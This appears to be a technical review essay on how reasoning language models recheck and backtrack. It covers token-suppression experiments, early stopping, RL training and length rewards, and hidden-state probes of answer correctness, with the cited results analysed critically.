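Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, suppressed 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check", "verify" and "again". They drew the list from traces that QwQ-32B had written on AIME 2025. During generation, they lowered the scores of all tokens containing these words so far that the model almost never picked one. On three sets of competition problems, this shortened the traces of three reasoning models by 13 to 31%. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons, with changes ranging from −2 to +6 points.

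The rise in accuracy under the ban doesn't necessarily mean that rechecking is useless, because models can reflect without the marker words. In one of Qwen3-32B's traces under the ban, the model still notices that one of its solutions doesn't fit the problem and discards it at once. Accuracy may also have risen because the traces were shorter. Wang and colleagues counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, and shorter traces reach that limit less often.

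A prompt meant to make the model skip its reasoning altogether lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 67% to 40%, while banning the words that usually introduce a check made almost no difference. The model's accuracy evidently depends on much of the reasoning in its trace, but not on those words.

The ban lowers scores more on some visual tasks. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, lost 7.3 points on the EMMA-mini benchmark when its traces became 60% shorter. It lost about 2 points on each of three other image benchmarks.

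*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Penalizing eight marker words shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each, with minimal loss of accuracy. In the same work, inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times more likely, which suggests one reason models repeat themselves so much. Some reflections may occur because the model has just reflected, whether or not anything is left to check.

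*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective method. It targets "self-affirmation" reflections, which only confirm what the model has just written. Models tend to give "Wait" a lower probability when it opens one of these reflections than when it opens another kind, so the method blocks the word only where its probability is below a chosen threshold. At the best threshold for each of five models, traces became 8 to 19% shorter, and average accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the original.

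Those figures are slightly optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen on the same benchmarks used for evaluation. Results at a fixed threshold of 0.9 are more informative. This threshold blocks every "wait" except those the model is nearly certain to write. With it, accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems changed by at most 0.6 points in any model, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all five, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Any one of the AIME drops could easily be noise, but a drop in all five models suggests that some of the blocked checks were catching errors on hard problems.

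Most of these interventions have results on AIME 2024, so the table compares them on that benchmark. The last row shows an experiment in which Kang and colleagues ended the trace at the first candidate answer.

| Intervention | Model | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append "Wait" (Muennighoff and colleagues) | s1, 32B | 50% → 57% | Longer |
| Ban 17 words (Wang and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | 73.3% → 71.3% | −16% |
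| | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% → 69.3% | −26% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 81.3% → 83.3% | −16% |
| Block "wait" below a probability of 0.9 (Liu and colleagues) | QwQ-32B | 78.3% → 76.7% | −8% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 80.4% → 78.8% | −9% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4% → 66.3% | −10% |
| Stop at the first candidate (Kang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 82.1% → 77.9% | −29% |

With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points. Wang and colleagues ran each problem five times and Liu and colleagues eight times, which reduces the noise but adds no new problems. Qwen3-32B gains 2 points in one study and loses 1.6 in the other. Both changes are smaller than the value of one problem, so I wouldn't read much into either.

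### Is a confirming check still a safeguard?

One could argue that most checks should confirm the answer, and that rechecking may still be worthwhile because it catches the rare error.

The argument is easier to assess with a formula. Let e be the share of first answers that are wrong, c the share of those that a check corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

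gain = e · c − (1 − e) · s

Suppose that 5% of first answers are wrong, and that checking corrects half of them and spoils 0.5% of the right ones. Accuracy then rises by 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.005, or about 2 percentage points. Although checking corrects half of the wrong answers, only 2.5% of checks are corrective and about 97% change nothing. These proportions are close to those Kang and colleagues observed, so a small share of corrective checks is compatible with very good checking as well as very bad checking.

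Qwen3-8B made about a quarter more errors when its rechecking was cut off. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to spot candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's traces at the first one. Averaged over the five benchmarks, this shortened the traces by 29.9% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the share of wrong answers rose from 15.3% to 19.1%.

Models recheck a great deal on easy problems such as those in Math500, the easiest benchmark, and Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. When they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer on Math500, it used half as many tokens, but its error rate more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. On AIME 2025, which is much harder, the error rate rose by only a fifth, from 29.2% to 35.0%. Rechecking therefore removed a larger share of the errors on Math500, even though it had looked more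 wasteful there.

That conclusion needs some caution, because three points on Math500 are only 15 problems. The detector also makes mistakes. If it takes an intermediate result for an answer, it stops the model before the first real answer, and some of the lost accuracy would then come from unfinished solutions. This may partly explain why the loss of 3.8 points is slightly larger than the gains of 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues measured between first and final answers in uninterrupted traces.

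Still, the safeguard argument is stronger after this test than the corrective share alone would suggest. Banning marker words does much less harm than ending the trace early because a model that can't write "Wait" can still check its work in other words, while ending the trace stops all checking.

The argument is much weaker for a fifth or eighth confirmation. A repeated check adds protection only if it can fail differently from the previous one, for instance because the model uses another method. Going over the same steps again tends to reproduce the same mistake, and Chen and colleagues found that most of the checks DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ made after reaching an answer repeated the same steps.

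Kang and colleagues tried to keep the useful checks by adding a second small model, which reads the question and predicts whether reflection is likely to correct a mistake. If so, the trace can continue to the third candidate answer. This reduced the average loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens. Other settings saved 12% with a loss of 1 point, or 41% with a loss of about 8. Whether these savings are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer matters to the user. The second model also makes its prediction before Qwen3-8B starts writing, so it can't take into account whether the eventual answer looks right or wrong.

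## Which training signals make a model recheck more or less?

Appending "Wait" or ending a trace early changes how much a model rechecks in one answer. Training can have a lasting effect, often without rewarding rechecking directly. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for right answers and correct use of formatting tags, and the model began rechecking far more often. But the same kind of reward can also produce a model that never backtracks, and a small bonus for brevity can reduce the rechecking that earlier training produced.

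### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, compares attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If A is positive, training makes each token of the attempt more likely in the context where it appeared. If A is negative, training makes each token less likely. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the model.)

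Suppose a model writes 16 attempts at a problem, all with the tags in the right place, and eight have the correct answer. The answer reward then has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so A is +1 for a correct attempt and −1 for an incorrect one.

| | Right | Wrong | Sum of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attempts with a recheck | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 10 attempts without a recheck | 3 | 7 | −4 |

When rechecking appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, training makes the model more likely to recheck on similar problems, even if nobody has defined rechecking.

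Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, A. If a correct attempt contains one useful check and five pointless ones, training reinforces all six, which may be one reason confirmatory checks are so common.

Training can make backtracking more likely even when attempts that backtrack score below average. In the example from the previous section, a model goes wrong in 50 of 100 attempts, backtracks in 20 of those and repairs 10, so it gets 60% right overall but only 50% when it backtracks. The 20 attempts that backtracked scored 0.1 below the average, and the 30 that carried on after going wrong scored 0.6 below it. Training penalises both choices, but it penalises carrying on much more, and because the probabilities at that point must add up to 1, backtracking becomes more likely. This requires the model to respond differently when an attempt has gone wrong than when it is on track.

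Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs, and a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. In the Sudoku experiments in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles before training, and its reward stayed at 0.1 during training, the amount it got for using the required tags.

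### What DeepSeek measured in R1-Zero

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. To track reflection, three people listed words they associated with it, including "verify", "wrong" and "check", and merged their lists. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training.

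Some of that rise may only reflect the longer responses. A fivefold rise also means that the words weren't absent at the start.

The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers call this spike an "aha moment" and take it as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages.

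A more ordinary explanation for at least part of the spike is a change in the response limit. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that step. An attempt that hits the limit never gets to its answer, so the old limit penalized very long traces, and doubling it made additional checks less risky. This change can't explain the occasional uses before step 7,000, but it may well explain the later spike.

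The trace that DeepSeek printed to illustrate the moment is also less impressive than its fame suggests, because the extract ends before any correction appears. The model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", announces an aha moment and starts again by squaring both sides, as it had before.

Critics have questioned whether there was a moment of discovery. *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, a 2025 pilot study cited by Kang and colleagues, argues that self-reflection is often superficial and doesn't improve results. Gandhi and colleagues investigated more directly by looking for the behaviour in base models before any reinforcement learning, and then changing how much of it was there.

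### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

Their task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires search but very little mathematical knowledge.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way. Each went through 250 steps of PPO, the algorithm GRPO derives from, with four attempts per problem. A right answer earned 1 point and the correct format 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. At around step 30, Qwen began writing much longer responses and solving more problems. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only 30%.

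GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the models' responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. Before training, the Qwen base model already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which did little backtracking.

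To test whether these behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues trained the models to use some of them before reinforcement learning, which they call priming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown problems under each of five sets of instructions. One set allowed only backtracking, three allowed backtracking and one other behaviour, and one called for all four. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of the resulting traces and ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

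Priming with backtracking helped both models greatly, and Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. The reward therefore selected the behaviours that were useful for Countdown, rather than just preserving whatever the examples contained.

Three controls narrow down the cause:

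- Some examples contained an empty chain of thought, and others contained placeholder tokens as long as the real traces. Llama reached only about 30 to 35% after either, so extra length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training on the empty chains even stopped Qwen from exploring the four behaviours.
- Another set contained all four behaviours but only wrong answers. Llama did as well with these examples as with right ones.
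- The last control replaced Countdown with ordinary mathematical text from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages. Qwen-2.5-32B picked out documents that showed the behaviours and rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of this and then matched Qwen on Countdown. An equally large set with few of the behaviours helped little.

The result with wrong answers is the most surprising. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can still be mostly sound, and a model can learn from it how to try a combination, check it against the target and move on to another. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model which attempts succeed.

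Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours are a causal factor in improvement, and the controls support that for Countdown. But all five behavioural sets contained backtracking, so the experiment doesn't fully separate its effect from those of the other behaviours or show whether verification alone would have been enough. Countdown also strongly favours backtracking, because it rewards trying one combination after another.

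Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one solution after another until one worked. A count of written checks would fall at that stage, even though the model was still rejecting wrong solutions.

### How much backtracking should the examples contain?

Cai and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside Countdown. They first used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eight kinds of puzzle, one at a time. On most of them, the model went straight from the question to the answer without backtracking. On List Functions, where the model has to infer a rule that turns one list into another, its accuracy rose from 20% to 71% while its responses got shorter. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't always produce more backtracking, because it reinforces whatever works on the task, and some tasks don't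 need backtracking.

On Countdown, the model backtracked, but badly. In one trace, it calculates that 14 × 2 + 45 + 17 + 8 is 98, rejects this because the target is 194, and then repeats the calculation a few lines later.

The researchers then wrote their own examples with an exact number of backtracks. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a program to find the solution and inserted wrong branches into the correct path. In each backtrack, the example enters a wrong branch, returns to the last good decision and continues from there. For Arc 1D, where the model has to find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells, a backtrack means trying a wrong rule first. They trained three models on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B, in that order.

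| Task | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 90 / 94 / 92 | 87 / 92 / 85 | 86 / 89 / 87 | 85 / 91 / 83 |
| Countdown | 39 / 39 / 38 | 70 / 59 / 63 | 61 / 58 / 48 | 32 / 31 / 44 |
| Sudoku | 14 / 12 / 10 | 0 / 21 / 23 | 29 / 32 / 25 | 0 / 28 / 27 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracks in the examples. Arc 1D works best with none, Countdown with one and Sudoku with five or more. The Countdown result is the most convincing, because one backtrack is best for all three models and clearly better than none. It also held in a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which reached 48% with one backtrack and 29 to 35% with any other number.

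The Sudoku result is much less reliable. Qwen2.5-3B scores 14%, 0%, 29% and 0% as the number of backtracks rises, which looks more like training that sometimes collapses than a smooth effect of backtracking. Three tasks are also too few to establish a rule about difficulty, since they differ in many other ways.

These accuracies don't measure how often the trained models backtrack, but the token counts offer indirect evidence. For Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, Cai and colleagues list 109 tokens for training examples with no backtracks and 796, 883 and 745 for those with one, two and three. These are probably the lengths of the trained model's answers, because examples with three backtracks would hardly be shorter than examples with one. If so, a model trained on one backtrack per example writes about seven times as much as a model trained on none, and probably backtracks many times per puzzle.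 This would mean that the examples only introduced backtracking and the reward then made it more frequent. On Arc 1D, each additional backtrack in the examples adds only about 200 tokens, which is consistent with the model backtracking as many times as its examples did.

Like Gandhi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues found that examples with wrong answers were about as useful as examples with right ones, on six of the seven tasks where they could compare the two. They couldn't make the comparison on Sudoku because these examples came from the model's own attempts, and it never solved a puzzle. But when they shuffled the examples they had written with backtracks, pairing each question with the trace for another, reinforcement learning almost stopped working.

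In a Countdown trace from the shuffled training, the model subtracts 48 from 951 and gets 885 instead of 903. It then writes "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution" and goes back to step 2. After two more steps it reaches 933, writes that this matches the problem, and answers with an expression that has little to do with its calculation. The model had learned the wording of backtracking without connecting it to the problem. Examples can therefore contain mistakes and still be useful, as long as the reasoning is about the question.

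There is also preliminary evidence from mathematics. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite worked solutions from the MATH collection to include one mistake and its correction. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct got 25.7% right with these examples and 20.8% with the original solutions. The stronger model may also have improved the solutions in other ways, so a fairer comparison would have had it rewrite both sets and add a corrected mistake to only one.

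### Examples can increase rechecking without improving it

Countdown and Sudoku puzzles force a model to abandon wrong branches. In ordinary mathematics, most reflection confirms an answer, which raises the question of what a model learns from training examples full of confirmations.

Kang and colleagues took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at its first, second, and so on up to its sixth candidate answer, and had the original model finish the response from there. The six resulting training sets differed in the amount of reflection. Each contained 28 million tokens, so the number of questions ranged from 3,405 in the set with the longest traces to 6,754 in the set with the shortest.

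After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct reproduced the amount of rechecking in their training traces. Models trained on the longest traces wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first candidate answer than models trained on the shortest. Their accuracy was also 4.05 percentage points higher on average, even though they were trained on half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the additional rechecking accounted for only 0.3.

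Kang and colleagues suggest that a training trace with many reflections shows several ways to solve the same problem, and that this variety improves the model's first answer. The model might instead have learned to check its intermediate steps, which would also improve its first answer. That seems less likely, because the models used about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer whichever training set they had learned from.

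Perhaps the examples contained too few real corrections. To test this, Kang and colleagues took about 6,000 problems, each with two traces by Qwen3-8B, one with at least one correction and one with only confirmations of a right answer. They then varied the share of problems shown with the correcting trace from 0 to 100%.

| Share of correcting traces | Llama: wrong answers corrected next | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: wrong answers corrected next | Qwen: accuracy |
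|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

The share of correcting traces made almost no difference. Llama learned a great deal from the examples, since its accuracy had been 7.9% before fine-tuning, but it didn't learn to correct itself. Even the 100% set may have contained few corrections, because a correcting trace can also contain many confirmations. Still, if a few thousand demonstrations of self-correction have no effect on it, more seem unlikely to help much.

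Imitation may be the wrong way to teach correction, since a model that copies someone else's traces never has to correct its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, but it didn't teach correction much better. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Both models had already learned from long traces, so the comparison is not evidence of what reinforcement learning would do for a model that hardly reflects.

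In Countdown, by contrast, priming with backtracking roughly doubled Llama's final accuracy. The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues count only what comes after the first candidate answer, and in Countdown a model usually has to reject several combinations before it has any answer to propose. In their figures, this earlier backtracking would raise the accuracy of the first answer.

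### Rewards for shorter traces

A reward for the right answer doesn't make unnecessary checks costly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, studied several ways of adding a cost, mainly with DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They write the total reward as

R = C + λ · S

where C is usually the reward for correctness, S depends on the length, and λ determines when S applies.

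The simplest method is to set a low length limit during training, so that any response over the limit counts as wrong. This is the opposite of what DeepSeek did at step 8,200. Results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show how much text this removes:

| Length limit in training | Average tokens | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
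| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

On average, the first cut reduces the model's output by 71% and its score by 1.6 points. The score falls more on AIME 2024, by 4.1 points. Over 75% of the model's responses on that benchmark had been longer than 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. A fixed limit removes useful work on hard problems as well as unnecessary work on easy ones.

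Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose a bonus called LASER. A right answer earns 1 point, plus 0.5 if the response is within a target length. A wrong answer loses 0.5 points whatever its length. Long right answers therefore still score higher than wrong ones, unlike under a hard length limit.

We can work out when a further check is worthwhile under this rule. Let p be the chance that the current answer is wrong and c the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer. Suppose that the check never spoils a right answer but takes the response past the target length. The expected change in reward is

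1.5 · p · c − 0.5 · (1 − p)

because a correction raises the reward from −0.5 to 1, and a check on an answer that was already right loses the bonus. If the check corrects half of all wrong answers, it pays only when p is above 40%. Without the bonus, it would pay at any p above zero. With p at 5%, a check that catches half of the errors is a useful safeguard for the user, but this reward would train the model to skip it.

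The target length therefore matters a lot, and one target can't suit every problem. A second version, LASER-D, sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of the model's attempts succeed, and gives each group its own target. It adjusts the targets about every 20 steps as the model changes. LASER-DE, a variant, also encourages longer exploration after wrong answers. With these two methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 points on AIME 2024 and used 63% fewer tokens.

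A gain of 6.1 points is about two problems out of 30. Some of it may come from the reinforcement learning itself, because the comparison is with the distilled model, which had learned only by imitation. Even so, a 63% cut with no loss of accuracy is much better than what the hard limit achieved.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that the trained models make fewer redundant and unhelpful self-reflections. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model rechecks its answer repeatedly, while the model trained with LASER-D answers immediately. But one would expect fewer reflections in any trace that is 63% shorter. Showing that training removed the unhelpful ones would require measuring how often the model still corrects a wrong answer, because better first answers could hide a loss of that ability.

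### A proof about dead ends

A model can learn to backtrack even when its reward includes a length penalty. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that in a simple model of reasoning, training with such a reward produces backtracking, while fine-tuning on perfect solutions doesn't.

They represent reasoning as a walk through a graph. The walk starts at a source and reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K pairs of nodes. L parallel edges connect the two nodes in each pair, and a single edge connects each pair to the next. Each branch ends in a leaf, which is the target on one branch and a dead end on the others.

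The "language model" in this proof chooses its next edge based only on the edge it has just taken. Before any further training, it is equally likely to take any edge at a node, including the one it arrived by.

Retreating from a dead end is very slow for such a model. After it crosses a pair of nodes on the way back, one edge leads further back and L edges lead towards the dead end again. The chance of continuing the retreat is therefore 1/(L + 1), or one in six if L is 5. The model has to choose correctly at every pair, and each wrong choice sends it back towards the dead end, so the expected retreat time grows by a factor of about L with each additional pair.

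Wei and Kim compare two kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning uses only the shortest paths from the source to the leaves. These paths never go backwards, so the training has no effect on what the model does during a retreat. The chance of continuing stays at 1/(L + 1).
- RLVR uses the model's own walks. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each step. Many of these walks enter a wrong branch first, and those in which the model retreats without turning round are shorter, so training favours them.

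After supervised fine-tuning, the expected number of steps to the target is proportional to W · Lᴷ, where W is the number of branches, K is the number of pairs in each branch and L is the number of parallel edges. After RLVR, it is proportional to W · K. With three branches, ten pairs in each and five parallel edges, that is about 29 million steps after supervised fine-tuning and 30 after RLVR, ignoring constant factors.

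In this proof, the length penalty affects what the model learns more than the reward for success does. Every walk continues until it finds the target, so all walks earn the same reward and differ only in length. The penalty therefore trains the model to leave dead ends quickly. In the experiments by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, it trains the model to stop checking an answer it already has. Which of these a model learns depends on where it wastes steps.

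The theorem is also a weaker argument against supervised fine-tuning than the paper's title suggests, because Wei and Kim show that a base model trained to imitate the RLVR model's walks becomes just as efficient at backtracking. Training on perfect solutions fails because they contain no dead ends. This fits the experiments by Cai and colleagues, in which training on examples without backtracks gave much worse results on Countdown than training on examples with one backtrack, even after reinforcement learning. The theorem's negative result doesn't apply to distilled models such as DeepSeek's, because they learn from traces that already contain plenty of backtracking.

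The graph leaves out much of what makes backtracking difficult in practice. The model has no information about which target it is looking for and no record of which branches it has tried, so it may enter the same wrong one again. More importantly, it never has to detect an error, because the only edge from a dead end leads back. A reasoning model that has written down a wrong answer can just as easily stop there, and no reward for efficient retreating will help unless something in the model distinguishes that answer from a right one.

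## Does the model register internally that an answer is right or wrong?

Researchers have trained probes on the hidden states of models of very different sizes and found that these states differ between right and wrong answers. The difference is harder to interpret, because a probe can predict that an answer is right from clues unrelated to checking it.

### How a correctness probe works

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the answers that reasoning models state partway through a trace. They built the training data in three steps:

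1. They cut each trace where a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", so that each piece followed one line of reasoning.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the known one. Pieces without an answer went into a neighbouring piece that had one.
3. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece and labelled it right or wrong.

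The probe learns to predict the label from the hidden state. In its simplest form, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With h = (3, 1), w = (1, −2) and b = 0, the sum is 1 and p is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to get a high p and wrong answers a low one. The list w is also a direction in the space of hidden states. Zhang and colleagues also tried probes with an extra layer, but many of their final probes didn't have one.

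The experiments covered QwQ-32B and five distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and the logic puzzle set KnowLogic, with at most 1,000 training questions from each.

The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher p than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The best probe, for the 32-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on AIME, scored above 0.9.

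A probe can rank answers well and still give misleading probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. If 75% of the answers that the probe gives a probability near 0.8 are right, the gap is 0.05. The average gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 over the 24 combinations of model and dataset. It exceeded 0.1 in three of them, although the paper's text describes all the gaps as below 0.1. Two of the three were on AIME, where the test set had at most 30 problems.

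Probes trained on one mathematics collection ranked answers from another fairly well, but their probabilities were not always accurate. On AIME, the Llama probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76, but its predicted probabilities differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.28. It probably overestimated accuracy because about 77% of the model's stated answers were right on MATH, compared with 35% on AIME. When probes trained on mathematics were tested on logic puzzles, the AUROC fell to between 0.56 and 0.63.

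The probe can also tell a model when to stop. Zhang and colleagues ended the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's traces on MATH at the first answer with p above a threshold:

| Threshold | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | – |
| 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly worse. It gave about 82.5% at a token cost where the probe gave 87.4%.

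Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode correctness but don't use it efficiently. The savings from stopping early show that the model keeps writing after an outside observer could have stopped it, but not that it ignores the signal. An answer with a 0.9 probability of being right still has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If the model is rewarded only for right answers, that chance can be enough to make one more check worthwhile, so a model could use the signal and still keep checking.

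### Is the probe reading correctness or difficulty?

A hidden state also contains information about the question, and hard questions get more wrong answers. Take the invented model from earlier, which gets 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones right. Suppose that half of its problems are easy, and that a probe can tell only whether a problem is easy. Among the right answers, 75% come from easy problems, and among the wrong ones only 12.5% do. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

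0.75 × 0.875 + ½ (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) ≈ 0.81

The imaginary probe would do about as well as the Llama probe without any information about a particular answer. The early-stopping result has the same weakness, because a rule that stops sooner on easy problems would also beat one that always stops after the same number of answers.

Researchers can compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem to test whether a probe detects errors or only tells problems apart. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mostly with ordinary instruction-tuned models. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B, trained on 100 problems, had an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 others. Choosing the attempt it rated best out of 12 at the same problem gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's choice was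 slightly worse than a random one (70% against 72%). Most of the 3B probe's AUROC therefore seems to come from telling problems apart.

Some signal remains when right and wrong attempts at the same problem are compared. In Qwen2.5-3B, error scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts than for right ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the wrong attempt would score higher about 65% of the time. In the one reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested, a distilled Qwen with 7 billion parameters, right attempts had the higher error scores, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts, so that result is weak evidence either way. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that pass their hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states add little to what difficulty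 already predicts when different questions are compared, but they still separate two answers to the same question.

The text of the trace also contains clues to whether an answer is right. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe of the hidden states with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. On hard mathematics problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the text classifier had 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided beforehand that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe uses information from the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that. After they removed the effect of difficulty, length and three similar variables,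 the probe's AUROC was still well above chance, at 0.73 and 0.72.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal, because their probe did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which didn't have that training. But that model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the distilled model's probe had over 6,000. Yuan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe can evidently read the signal in a model without reasoning training.

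### How one model checks its answers in Countdown

Probes don't show how the signal arises. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced it through the layers of one small model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. After training, the model always wrote in the same format, with a verdict in brackets after each attempt, so the researchers knew exactly where in the text to look for a check. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, for example, it marked 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 as "(not 28)" and 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 as "(this works)".

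They first trained a probe at every layer on the hidden state just before the opening bracket, to predict whether the verdict would be "this" or "not". After the first few layers, accuracy was usually above 90%. The next token at that point is the bracket, so the probe isn't just detecting the word the model is about to write. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden state could also make the model announce a solution it hadn't found, although the evidence for this is individual examples.

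Lee, Sun and colleagues next looked for the weights that push the model towards each verdict. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the current hidden state. In every layer, they picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's "solved" direction and the 50 most similar to its "unsolved" direction. They then used the model's output layer to see which words each vector promoted. In the later layers, many "solved" vectors promoted words such as "yes", "exactly" and "correct", and many "unsolved" vectors promoted words such as "failed" and "not enough". The words for success were often English, and the words for failure were often Chinese.

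When the researchers switched off the "solved" vectors, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to 0.70 (a figure caption gives 0.54), but it remained the most likely word. These vectors therefore did not decide the verdict, and something earlier in the model had to be supplying the result of the comparison.

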